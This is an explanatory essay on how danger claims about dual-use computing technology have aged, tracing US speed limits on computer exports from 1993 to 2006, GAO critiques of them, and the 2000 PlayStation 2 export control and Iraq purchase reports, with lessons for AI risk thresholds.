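# Dual-use danger claims about computing that aged badly, and what they teach about AI thresholds

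## What a danger claim about computing says, and how to check it later

Since the 1990s, governments, companies and researchers have repeatedly called a computing technology too dangerous to export, publish or release. In April 2000, Japan's Trade Ministry required special permits to export the PlayStation 2, a Sony games console whose fast image processing resembled that of missile guidance systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Deepfakes, which are lifelike fake images, video and sound generated by AI, did not sway voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. But they have clearly harmed private people whose faces appear in fake sexual pictures.

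A danger claim is a public judgement that a technology can cause serious harm if someone exports, publishes or releases it. In computing, such claims nearly always concern dual-use technology, which has civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) points out that US export controls began with plainly military items, whereas AI, quantum computing and space technology more often come from commercial firms, which makes them harder to regulate. Restricting a missile part has little effect on civilians, but restricting a fast processor affects every laboratory, bank and film studio that wants one.

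Regulators therefore seldom forbid a dual-use technology outright. Instead, they set a threshold, a level of performance or ability above which a restriction or safeguard applies. Danger is hard to measure, so the threshold usually relies on a proxy that is easy to measure, such as processor speed or the amount of computation used to train an AI model. That proxy can be a poor measure of danger. Around 1999, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, reported that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" dividing levels of computing power by military usefulness, but the government continued to license computers by speed.

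Uplift is how much a technology improves a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for society as a whole and calls it marginal risk. Its examples show how much this risk depends on the existing tools. A language model that anyone can download may give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the internet already held that information, and two studies available in early 2024 found that the models gave no significant advantage in finding it. The paper rated the added risk from image models as considerable. People had long used Photoshop to fake sexual pictures, but that took some skill. Once a user has adjusted a downloadable image model to depict a particular person, non-experts can make such pictures on a laptop.

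### How an export licence works

Governments act on danger claims about hardware mainly through export licences, which a firm must apply for before sending a listed product abroad. The *Basic Documents* (2015) of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that now coordinates such lists, describe the recommended procedure. The exporter names the buyer and the final user, describes the goods, and attaches an end-use certificate, in which the recipient gives assurances about how it will use them. Officials check whether the quantity and technical specification fit the stated purpose, whether the parties are reliable, and whether another government has refused a similar sale. Some consult the intelligence services. Exporters have their own list of warning signs, such as a customer who offers cash, turns down the usual installation service or seems not to understand the product.

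Officials can then refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as proof of delivery. They may also inspect the goods after shipment, though the *Basic Documents* say that nobody can enforce such visits and that regular visits cannot guarantee permanent compliance. For less sensitive cases, a general licence lets firms ship without asking each time, provided they keep records.

A licence requirement is not a ban, although it can work as one. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a policy under which American firms can seek licences to sell certain advanced AI chips, such as AMD's MI325X, to China and Macau if they meet conditions that include independent laboratory testing in the United States. Applications to re-export the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse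 by default and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise.

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export licensing through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949, without a treaty, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry count 17 members, of which only the United States controlled re-exports, and describe decades of smuggling. In the most notorious breach, in the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with restricted computer controls for machine tools, and Soviet submarines became quieter as a result. Norway's trade ministry had recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's had recorded them as older models that CoCom did not list.

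Galeev and Sastry still judge that the embargo worked "for all intents and purposes", but their own evidence makes this hard to test. Soviet agencies bid against one another for the Western machines that got through, so a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist operator and the Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. This waste caused some of the Soviet lag in computing, and its effect is hard to separate from the embargo's.

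CoCom ended on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 founding states, including Russia. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by a US security non-profit, now lists 42 members. The arrangement does not target any particular country. Members agree on common lists by consensus, but each decides alone whether to license a sale. A state that approves a sensitive sale that another member refused in the previous three years only has to tell the others within 60 days.

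To qualify for the dual-use list, an item must be a "major or key" element of some military capability. Members then consider whether countries outside the group already supply it, whether governments can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime covers it. These considerations mostly concern whether a rule would work rather than whether the item is dangerous.

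### Five steps from a technology to a useful restriction

A danger claim that comes with a demand for restriction assumes five things:

1. The technology has the ability in question.
2. The wrong people can get it.
3. They choose it over the tools they already have.
4. Harm follows despite the defences.
5. The proposed restriction would prevent that harm.

The claim can fail at any of them. Suppose a company writes route-planning software for hikers, and a border ministry asks for an export ban, warning that smugglers abroad will use the software to evade patrols. The software may be unable to find unwatched paths without the patrol timetable, which smugglers lack. It may run only on the company's own servers, and the company may know its customers well enough to keep smugglers out. Smugglers who can get it may keep paying local guides, who know the hills better and also carry the goods.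 If smugglers do use it, the patrols may buy a copy and wait at the paths it recommends. And even if the harm occurs as the ministry feared, the ban may achieve nothing because a foreign firm sells an equivalent. A fair assessment would then record that the ministry was right about the danger but wrong about the remedy.

If each of the five assumptions has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A claim can therefore sound convincing at every step and still be more likely wrong than right. But this calculation covers only one route to harm. If a technology opens ten independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending in harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, so showing that each route is unlikely to end in harm does not show that the technology is safe.

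Export control specialists have long used shorter versions of this list. In the late 1990s the Commerce and Defense Departments released *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer of US export limits on fast computers. Its three premises were that some problems of great importance to national security require such computers, that countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems, and that the computers have features that permit effective control. The study found plenty of applications that mattered for security, but ones that strongly satisfied all three premises were much harder to find. It called controls still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford thesis by Evans (2009), finds that international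 controls assume governments can know whom to target, control the transfer and define the item.

Neither list covers defences, but a six-point test of misuse claims by Kapoor and colleagues does. It requires an analyst to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, give evidence of added risk, estimate how easily new defences could follow, and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

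### Scoring an old claim

Scoring starts from a claim's exact words, because headlines drop conditions. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that on its own it does not demonstrate an increase in risk. A headline could easily turn their result into "Most studies of AI misuse are flawed," which is a stronger claim.

The scorer then has to specify the harm and the period, because a claim with neither can't be shown to be wrong. The border ministry's warning can be tested if it is restated as a prediction, for example that smuggling on a certain stretch of frontier will rise by a third within two years. Where the original speaker left the terms vague, the scorer must choose them and should try more than one reading, because the verdict may depend on the choice. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported no apparent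 effect on the outcome of the US midterms, and that experts think the real harm may be deeper divisions and lost trust. On that evidence, the scorer would mark a warning about swayed elections as wrong and leave one about lost trust undecided.

Claims that something "could" happen should be scored separately from claims that it "will". "Smugglers could use this program" is about ability, and one successful demonstration makes it true even if no smuggler ever uses it. "Smugglers will use this program" is a forecast of what smugglers will do. Speakers conflate the two, and so do critics who treat a harm that never came as proof that the ability was imaginary. A "could" claim with no probability attached is almost impossible to refute and not much help to an official who has to make a decision.

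A decision should be judged on what people knew when they made it. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues assessed the use of open models to search automatically for flaws in software, and rated the added risk as low. They said this rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. If one of those assumptions fails, the conclusion no longer holds, but that does not mean it was careless at the time. A later reader can check each assumption, which most danger claims do not allow.

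### Calibration and the two kinds of error

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose an agency issues ten warnings, each giving a 20 per cent chance of serious harm within five years. If the agency is well calibrated, about two of the ten harms should happen and the other eight should not.

Ten warnings are still too few to judge the agency by. If the true chance of harm is 20 per cent in each case and the cases are independent, there is an 11 per cent chance that none of the ten leads to harm and a 12 per cent chance that four or more do, so neither result would show that the agency had judged badly. With a hundred such warnings, the number of harms would be between 12 and 28 more than 95 per cent of the time, and a count of three would be strong evidence of bad judgement. Danger claims about computing are too few and too different from one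 another for that kind of test, and few of them give a probability, so it is better to examine them step by step.

A false alarm is a danger claim whose predicted harm did not occur in the stated form and period. It does not always reflect poor judgment, since the well-calibrated agency produces eight false alarms, and a warning can also prompt the defences that prevent the harm. A missed danger is a harm or ability that people judged unlikely, distant or minor and that then arrived.

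Missed dangers are harder to collect. A ministry's ban leaves a regulation and a newspaper story, but an expert who thinks a danger is remote may write only one sentence about it, or nothing. A search limited to famous warnings will find false alarms and warnings that came true, but no missed dangers, even if there were many.

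## Choosing the measure: speed limits on computer exports

American limits on computer exports are easier to examine than most danger claims because the government expressed the danger as a number. It changed that number seven times between 1993 and 2002. A November 1997 law required the President to justify each increase to Congress by reporting whether other countries already sold computers that fast, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed these justifications and repeatedly found them incomplete.

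### What officials feared from fast computers

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a Stanford University study of the controls, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The study sorted the military uses of fast computers into four groups: nuclear weapons, codebreaking, the design of advanced conventional weapons such as stealth aircraft, and military operations such as battlefield surveillance. Nuclear weapons and codebreaking had been the main reasons for the controls during the Cold War.

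A fast computer can simulate a nuclear explosion, but the simulation depends on data from real tests. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explained to Congress that a state with such data can use simulation to improve its weapons with fewer further tests and to hide its progress. In a June 1998 study, summarised in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the Energy Department expected faster computers to help China most, especially under a ban on all nuclear testing. India and Pakistan had gained useful data from their underground tests that May. Russia would gain less because it already had so much test experience. A new nuclear state would probably manage only simple designs, for which a personal computer was enough.

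Officials knew much less about the other uses. For a companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), GAO asked the Defense Department and other agencies how particular countries would use fast computers to develop missiles, chemical and biological weapons or conventional arms, but the agencies had no such information.

Speed was also a poor guide to what engineers could design. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules. The designers of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its day, used a Cray supercomputer with about a quarter of the power of later mass-produced Pentium multiprocessors.

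### How MTOPS worked

In 1991 the Commerce Department began to license computers by their composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating was calculated from a formula, so nobody had to run a program on the machine. The formula started with the maximum number of arithmetic operations each processor could complete in a microsecond if nothing held it up. It gave operations on short numbers less weight than operations on long ones, then combined the processors' ratings into a total smaller than their sum.

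GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives manufacturers' figures for the 550-megahertz Pentium III Xeon. One processor was rated at 1,283 MTOPS, or about 2.33 per megahertz, and each additional processor in the same machine added about 1,100, or 2 per megahertz. An eight-processor machine therefore came to 1,283 + 7 × 1,100 = 8,983 MTOPS.

The MTOPS formula did not account for how quickly a processor fetches data from memory or how quickly processors exchange it. Officials, companies and academics who met in December 1997 found that a machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). They still thought MTOPS was good enough for a single processor. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that the measure was out of date.

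Buyers could exceed the speed limit without a licence by building a cluster, a group of ordinary computers that work on separate parts of one problem, because each computer was slow enough to be sold freely. In May 1999 the Commerce Department's own technical advisers reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters with a performance of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the limit then in force for civilian buyers in China. But some problems cannot be divided into parts, and officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

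### Four tiers of country

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for exports above 195 MTOPS, and by 1994 the figure was 1,500. In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided the world into four tiers:

- Tier 1, 28 countries including Japan, Canada and most of Western Europe, needed no licence at any speed.
- Tier 2, 106 countries including South Korea, South Africa and much of Latin America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
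- Tier 3, 50 countries including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and from 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programmes.
- Tier 4, seven countries including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, remained under a virtual embargo.

Officials assigned each country to a tier based partly on its weapons programmes, export controls and relations with the United States. Most of the later argument concerned tier 3, where exporters had to work out whether a buyer was military. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to do this in China. Congress partly reversed the arrangement in the 1997 law, which required exporters to notify the government of every planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country and gave agencies ten days to object.

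### The Stanford method

Goodman and colleagues looked for a speed at which a limit would be both possible and worthwhile. They began with a lower bound, the speed below which they thought nobody could control the trade. A government can track a few room-sized machines that the manufacturer installs and maintains, but not thousands of small ones that pass through resellers and accept extra processors. They also allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

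Goodman and colleagues then looked for important military uses that needed more speed than this lower bound. They found a group of research and development uses from about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses from about 10,000, including weather forecasts precise enough for military planning. They proposed that the government set its limit between the lower bound and the first group, nearer one or the other depending on how cautious it wished to be. If no such range existed, they argued, the case for controls would fail. They wanted the government to repeat the exercise at least once a year.

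The study's forecasts implied that the range would keep moving. Once the lower bound reached 7,500, the research uses at 7,000 would fall below it, and at 16,000 the operational uses would too. Controls would then serve a purpose only if new, more demanding military uses had appeared. The study conjectured that most national security uses were already possible at speeds that could not be controlled, or would be by 2000. Some of these uses depended on communication between computers, which MTOPS did not measure, and the study warned that the government "should not delude itself" that its policy was holding them back.

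The administration's limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3 was at the top of the Stanford range for 1995. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was far below the speed that Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the 2,000 limit.

### The limits from 1996 to 2006

The table gives the tier 3 limit for civilian buyers, from GAO's reports and McLoughlin and Fergusson. The limit for military buyers rose to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000, and in August 2000 the government stopped distinguishing between the two. The right-hand column gives examples from the list of military uses in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 follow-up study by Goodman's team.

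| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Military computing newly below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Design of a strike aircraft; some submarine-hunting sensors |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Modelling the sea floor in shallow water for submarine design |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Turbulence around aircraft under extreme conditions |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Effects of blasts on underground structures |
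| January 2001 | 85,000 | A shell striking a tank, in three dimensions |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Ageing of nuclear weapons |
| April 2006 | New unit | |

The uses are only a rough guide to the speed a problem requires, because engineers tend to run it on the fastest machine they can afford, which may be faster than they need.

Between January 1996 and January 2002, the limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary processors doubled in power about every 18 months, according to a chart in the Los Angeles Times (1999). The ratings of personal computers fit that rate fairly well. A machine with a 350-megahertz Pentium II was rated at 408 MTOPS in 1998, and most new desktops were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 in 2004, which implies a doubling every 15 to 19 months. If the limit had doubled every 18 months from January 1996, it would have been 112,000 MTOPS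 in January 2002 instead of 190,000.

The average covers two very different periods. The limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, and by June 1999 officials were considering whether the rules covered the PlayStation 2's chip. Between July 1999 and January 2002, the limit doubled about every eight months, more than twice as fast as processor speeds did.

The limit could rise faster than processor speeds because officials tied it to bigger machines as well as faster chips. The 1999 limit matched a server with eight Pentium III processors of 1,750 MTOPS each, and the 2002 limit matched one with 32 Itanium processors of about 6,500 MTOPS each. The chips were 3.7 times as fast and there were four times as many of them, which accounts for nearly all of the fifteenfold rise between the two limits.

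The 1996 revision also removed most sales from the licensing system. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, while recorded exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330. GAO cautioned that the rule change might not explain all of these changes. The department had formally refused only one application in 1995, although exporters had withdrawn others, so the main effect of licensing was probably to let officials examine the buyer in advance and attach conditions to the sale.

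### Following the market

Computer companies thought the limits were always raised too late. In June 1999 Andrew Grove, the chairman of the chipmaker Intel, warned that by the end of the year shoppers would be able to buy a $1,200 computer that American firms might not be allowed to ship to China. Sanger (1999), in *Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, reported that Grove and other executives were asking for a limit of 12,300 MTOPS. The following month President Clinton announced that limit for civilian buyers.

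Even Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman and leading advocate of controls, softened his position on the speed limit. He had chaired a House committee on China's acquisition of American technology. In its May 1999 report, the committee attacked the Stanford finding that such computers could not be controlled. A few weeks later, Cox told the Los Angeles Times that "1995 was 1995" and that he had to listen to what Grove was telling him now. But he and the Democrat Norm Dicks still wrote that controls were essential, and both wanted to revive CoCom's joint controls with allies.

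James Lewis later took a view similar to industry's in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He argues that buyers got around the MTOPS limits by combining slower chips, that officials had to keep updating the limits to match what foreigners could already get, and that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He expects today's chip controls to have the same result.

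The evidence for the first two points is strong. The third is harder to establish, because Lewis does not estimate how China's industry would have developed without the limits. The controls also did not visibly hurt American sales in the early years. In 1998 American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no tier 3 sales to foreign competitors, and tier 3 countries bought only about 6 per cent of the fast computers that the United States exported between January 1996 and September 1997.

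William Reinsch, who ran the controls at the Commerce Department, made a more modest case for them, telling the Los Angeles Times that they slowed down the "bad guys" and left gaps in what they could obtain. A limit that only delays a rival can be worthwhile, even if it has to rise every year. But to judge whether the delay outweighs the limit's drawbacks, the government has to know what the rival would do with the machines.

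### GAO's objections

GAO accepted that computers were becoming faster and harder to control, but objected that the Stanford study gave no evidence or analysis for the speed below which it called machines "uncontrollable." For example, the study said that tracking becomes difficult once a manufacturer has sold somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. It also called the cost of preventing leaks intolerable without calculating it.

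The sponsors had also asked for an assessment of how well countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, but the study described only American uses. Goodman told GAO that the US government did not collect enough data on those countries' uses, and the study had recommended that it start doing so. The government relaxed the limits anyway, without doing its own threat assessment. Scientists at the national laboratories had gathered information on how other countries could use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, but the Commerce Department said that this information did not affect the decision.

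In 1999 GAO asked the Commerce Department to define "widely available" and "controllability", the terms on which the new limit was based. The department replied that they required judgement. The definitions mattered because estimates of the market varied widely. The Defense Department said that manufacturers would produce millions of computers with four and eight processors, while an industry forecast that the government itself had used put sales for 2000 at about 550,000 machines with four processors and fewer than 200,000 with eight. Customers also had to go back to the vendor to add processors, which gave the vendor some chance to keep track of the machines.

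The increase to 190,000 MTOPS rested on a worse forecast. The government named ten companies that it expected to sell servers with 32 Itanium processors in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. Officials had relied on what industry told them, and the Commerce Department had not done a formal study of foreign supply.

Defense officials told GAO that the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. Yet computers at or below that limit could meet 98 per cent of the US military's own computing needs. A 2001 report from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapon designers. The justification for the August 2000 increase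 had been similarly thin, covering only 22 of the 172 military uses that the 1998 study had listed below the limit set that August.

The government reasonably replied that the danger of what a buyer might do with a machine does not justify a limit that cannot keep the machine from the buyer. The State Department admitted gaps in the 2002 justification but said that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. The Commerce Department added that computing power was secondary in many military projects, although the only research it could cite for this was the Stanford study.

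GAO never said what the limit should have been, and its own criticisms were also in some tension. In 2000 it called the controls ineffective because clusters could exceed the limit, and in 2002 it complained that a higher limit would give countries machines they had struggled to build themselves. Both statements can be true, since a cluster may match a commercial machine's rating and still be much harder to use.

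GAO argued more persuasively that the government needed to know how rivals would use these computers even if it could not withhold them. In 2000 it recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures American forces would need. The Commerce Department replied that the best countermeasure was to make sure those forces kept access to the latest computers.

### What became of the exported machines

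At least two sales put American computers in weapons laboratories. After the United States refused several applications for nuclear-related sales to Russia, 16 IBM computers (17 according to GAO) reportedly reached Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

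Investigators found a Sun Microsystems computer at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a military research centre in China. A Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it in 1997 without a licence, and it went back to the United States that November.

The rules already required a licence for sales to weapons laboratories at these speeds. The failure was in screening buyers, which the 1996 revision had largely left to exporters. Inspections after delivery could not make up for this. China allowed none until 1998, and about 700 were still outstanding there in January 2002, although some of those computers had by then become too slow to need a check. An inspector could confirm that a machine was where it should be, but Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that its owner could easily hide how it was being used.

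Much less is known about the legal sales. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the United States approved the export of 4,092 fast computers to tier 3 countries, 1,924 of them to China. GAO estimated that 141 of the 4,092, or 3.4 per cent, might have been going to military or other sensitive users, because those computers had needed individual licences. The Commerce Department called the estimate misleading, and it could also be too low, since it leaves out any buyer who passed as a civilian.

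The warning that exported computers could reach weapons laboratories came true, but it is unclear whether they improved any weapon. Supporters of strict controls argued in 2001 that China had recently used supercomputers to improve its nuclear stockpile. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a Senate speech for this claim but do not link it to any exported computer. When GAO asked agencies whether countries of concern had secretly upgraded American computers beyond the limits, the agencies offered no evidence that any had.

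### Automatic increases and a new unit

Some experts wanted the limit to rise automatically. In an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), an advisory sub-panel called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and proposed an index instead. Later proposals that GAO collected would have tied the limit to the list of the world's 500 most powerful computers, or to the speed of chips already in mass production. These would have spared companies the long wait of 1996 to 1999, but a US official objected that an index tied to sales would have no basis in national security.

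A fixed speed limit becomes a worse measure of danger over time because computers get faster while the calculation needed for a given weapon stays much the same. After a few years the limit covers ordinary office machines. Any automatic increase solves that problem, but it also allows the export of computers fast enough for a military calculation once that speed becomes common, even if the calculation still matters. To find out whether it does, an official has to study the weapon and the country trying to build it.

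The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance in the United States on 24 April 2006. The new formula counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. It gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. According to GAO (2006), the President told Congress that the formula was easier to calculate and better at separating special-order supercomputers from machines that anyone could buy.

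This was probably a better measure of computers, but Congress had also asked about military uses and their effect on national security. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO found that the President had again not fully answered those questions. The new limit soon needed raising as well. According to the official rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the Wassenaar states agreed on a higher limit in December 2009, and the President's report on the change reached Congress in February 2011.

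## From classification to alarm: the PlayStation 2 in 2000

The PlayStation 2 was the subject of two separate danger claims in 2000. In the spring, Japan's Trade Ministry put the console under export control because of what it contained. The ministry had decided only that the console fitted a legal category. In December, an American website reported that Iraq had bought thousands of consoles to build a military supercomputer, but the reports of these purchases rested on unnamed sources. Later writers often conflate the two claims, as if the Iraqi purchases had proved the ministry right.

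### The Japanese controls

Sony launched the console in Japan on 4 March 2000 and shipped 1.4 million in the first month. The ministry classified the console and its eight-megabyte memory card as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons", according to *Sony*, a Reuters report (Chang, 2000). Anyone exporting more than 50,000 yen's worth of such goods, then about $479, needed the ministry's approval. A console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one abroad without approval, but not two. The Los Angeles Times reported a maximum penalty of five years in prison or a fine of $18,900. No games console had come under this law before, according to a Kyodo news agency report carried by Widescreen Review, but a Sony spokesman said that other Sony products had.

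The press gave two reasons for the controls, and the better known was image processing. The Los Angeles Times described a missile that carries a camera and sends pictures to a distant operator, who steers it. MacRumors' *Sony Playstation 2* (2000) repeated the example of the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that has to "see" its own way to the target. The console was an odd match for that job because its graphics hardware turned a mathematical description of a scene into a picture, whereas a missile that finds its own way has to work out from a picture where it is. Fast arithmetic helps with both tasks, but somebody would still have had to write the guidance software.

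The other reason was encryption, which many governments then controlled as a military technology. Game Developer, a trade website, gave it as the legal ground for controlling both the console and the card. Encryption explains the control on the card much better than missile guidance does, since eight megabytes of storage for saved games would be little help in guiding a missile. *Sony's Trojan Horse* (2000), in The Independent, explained the control differently, wrongly crediting the card with the console's "fast and fluid graphics".

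Accounts also differ on the timing. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) says the ministry acted twice, over encryption in early March and over weapons in April. But a ministry official told Reuters that the controls dated from March, and Sony said it had known about them since the launch. Probably the ministry acted once and the newspapers found out six weeks later.

The ministry had recent reasons to worry about civilian electronics. South Korea had sunk a North Korean submarine in December 1998 and found Japanese civilian radar and communications equipment in it. In January 2000 Japanese police arrested two men on suspicion of illegally shipping parts for anti-tank rocket launchers to Iran. The licence requirement was also mild. Sony officials told Reuters that it meant little more than extra paperwork and that they already had permission to export to the United States and Europe.

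The rule did cause some inconvenience. Kazuhiko Aoki, who worked on *Final Fantasy IX* at a studio in Hawaii, later recalled export restrictions on the PlayStation 2 test equipment he needed there, according to De Meo's *An Old PlayStation 2 Urban Legend Wasn’t True*.

On 18 April, two days after the first newspaper reports, the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, announced simpler procedures. "It is, after all, a general-purpose product," he said, as quoted in Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000). The console had already been classified as a general-purpose product, although Hong describes the change as a reclassification. Fukaya seems to have reduced the paperwork while still holding that the console belonged on the list.

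### The Iraq story

On 19 December 2000 the news and opinion site WorldNetDaily published a much more alarming claim in *Why Iraq's buying up Sony PlayStation 2's* (Farah, 2000). The article cited a secret report by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which reportedly stated that as many as 4,000 consoles had gone from the United States to Iraq in the previous two to three months. Unnamed intelligence sources told Farah that Iraq could link the consoles into a crude supercomputer. One passed on an expert's estimate that 12 to 15 consoles could control a drone, which Iraq might use to deliver chemical weapons. Others mentioned missile trajectories and the yield of nuclear devices. United Nations sanctions banned nearly all computer hardware from Iraq, but not games consoles.

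Farah named no source and did not reproduce the report. Some of the technical detail was careless, with the same processor described as 32-bit in one paragraph and 128-bit in another. The smuggling route was more plausible. Farah's sources said Jordanian and Turkish inspectors rarely examined shipments under 100 pounds. Each console weighed just over four pounds, so 4,000 would have needed at least 160 such shipments, or about two a day for three months.

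Three days later NBC News broadcast a weaker version, summarised in *NBC News Says Iraqis Buying Up Playstations* (Dunne, 2000). An informant had told US Customs that a group with ties to Iraq was buying thousands of PlayStations from toy shops in Detroit. Investigators found that the group, unable to get the PlayStation 2 during the Christmas shortage, had bought 1,400 original PlayStations, a much less powerful model from 1994. They could not confirm that any had reached Iraq.

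NBC's report suggests that Farah did not invent the investigation, but it gave a number of consoles almost two thirds lower, named a different model and left the destination uncertain. These corrections had little effect. *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried* (Krebs, 2000) reports that by 26 December several outlets, including NBC, were saying that PlayStation 2s were on their way from Detroit to groups linked to the Iraqi military.

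Sony called the story "completely unsubstantiated". Its spokeswoman, Molly Smith, told Krebs that the consoles were so scarce that anyone claiming to have a substantial number was probably joking. Majak, who ran export administration at the US Commerce Department, thought a determined government would look for something much more powerful than "a chip in a toy of some sort". Out-Law, a law firm's news service, repeated the view of a source close to British intelligence, anonymous like Farah's, who called the DIA's concern "complete cobblers" and said that Iraq had no shortage of PCs.

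The Register's *Iraq buys 4000 PlayStation 2s in world conquest bid* (2000) compared the report to early-1980s stories that the Soviet military was acquiring the Sinclair ZX81, a cheap British home computer, for its processor, supposedly to control nuclear missiles.

### How a legal category became evidence

Writers soon used the Japanese classification to support the Iraq story. Out-Law wrote that Japan had classified the console "as a military weapon", although the ministry's category described it as a general-purpose product. A press story quoted in a 2003 Eschaton blog post, *Playstations of Mass Destruction*, said that the news from Iraq "confirms the worst fears of the Japanese government". Years later We Are The Mighty, a website about the US military, reported the Iraqi purchases as fact and added that they had forced the American government to restrict exports of the console.

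The ministry's decision could not support any of this. Officials classify a product by comparing its features with a list, and they do not need to find that anyone has used it in a weapon, wants to, or would gain much by doing so. The console met a legal definition, and journalists reported this as evidence of a military use. The Japanese government had made no claim about Iraq or about linking consoles together, but when the Iraq story appeared, it looked as though two governments had independently reached the same conclusion.

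### Could Iraq have built the supercomputer?

The claim depends first on whether the consoles could do the work. De Meo gives one console a theoretical peak of 6.2 billion floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with fractional parts) a second, compared with about one billion for a high-end Pentium III PC. At that rate, 4,000 consoles together would reach almost 25 trillion a second.

The best evidence of the consoles' usable speed comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which linked 70 of them in 2003. *CASTEP on a Playstation?*, a set of slides by physicists interested in cheap hardware, reports that each console managed at most 0.9 billion operations a second when multiplying matrices, a task that should suit the chip well. The slides put the theoretical figure at 4.8 billion. At 0.9 billion each, 4,000 consoles would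 reach 3.6 trillion, but only if they lost no time exchanging data. In a first attempt to run a chemistry program, one console was roughly as fast as a PC with a 600-megahertz Pentium III.

Each console also had only 32 megabytes of memory. Several supercomputer experts told Markoff (2003, *Creating A Supercomputer from Playstations*) that this and the slow movement of data ruled out broader uses. The machine still ran useful simulations of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, so it was a real scientific computer for a narrow range of problems.

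Iraq would also have had to connect the consoles and write software for them. In *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations* (Huffman, 2000), Eric Newhouse of the website Videogame Review said that the PlayStation 2 could not link processors in parallel as shipped. On a security mailing list, Wilson (2000) objected that Sony already had a working cluster design, GScube, based on the console. Ferrell (2001) replied that GScube was an enhanced version that needed proprietary parts from several other manufacturers. Ferrell had the stronger argument, because even NCSA's cluster relied on a kit that Sony released after the console, with the Linux operating system, a disk drive and a network connection. In 2000, Iraq would have had to develop substitutes for all of these, which good engineers could have done, but it would have taken time.

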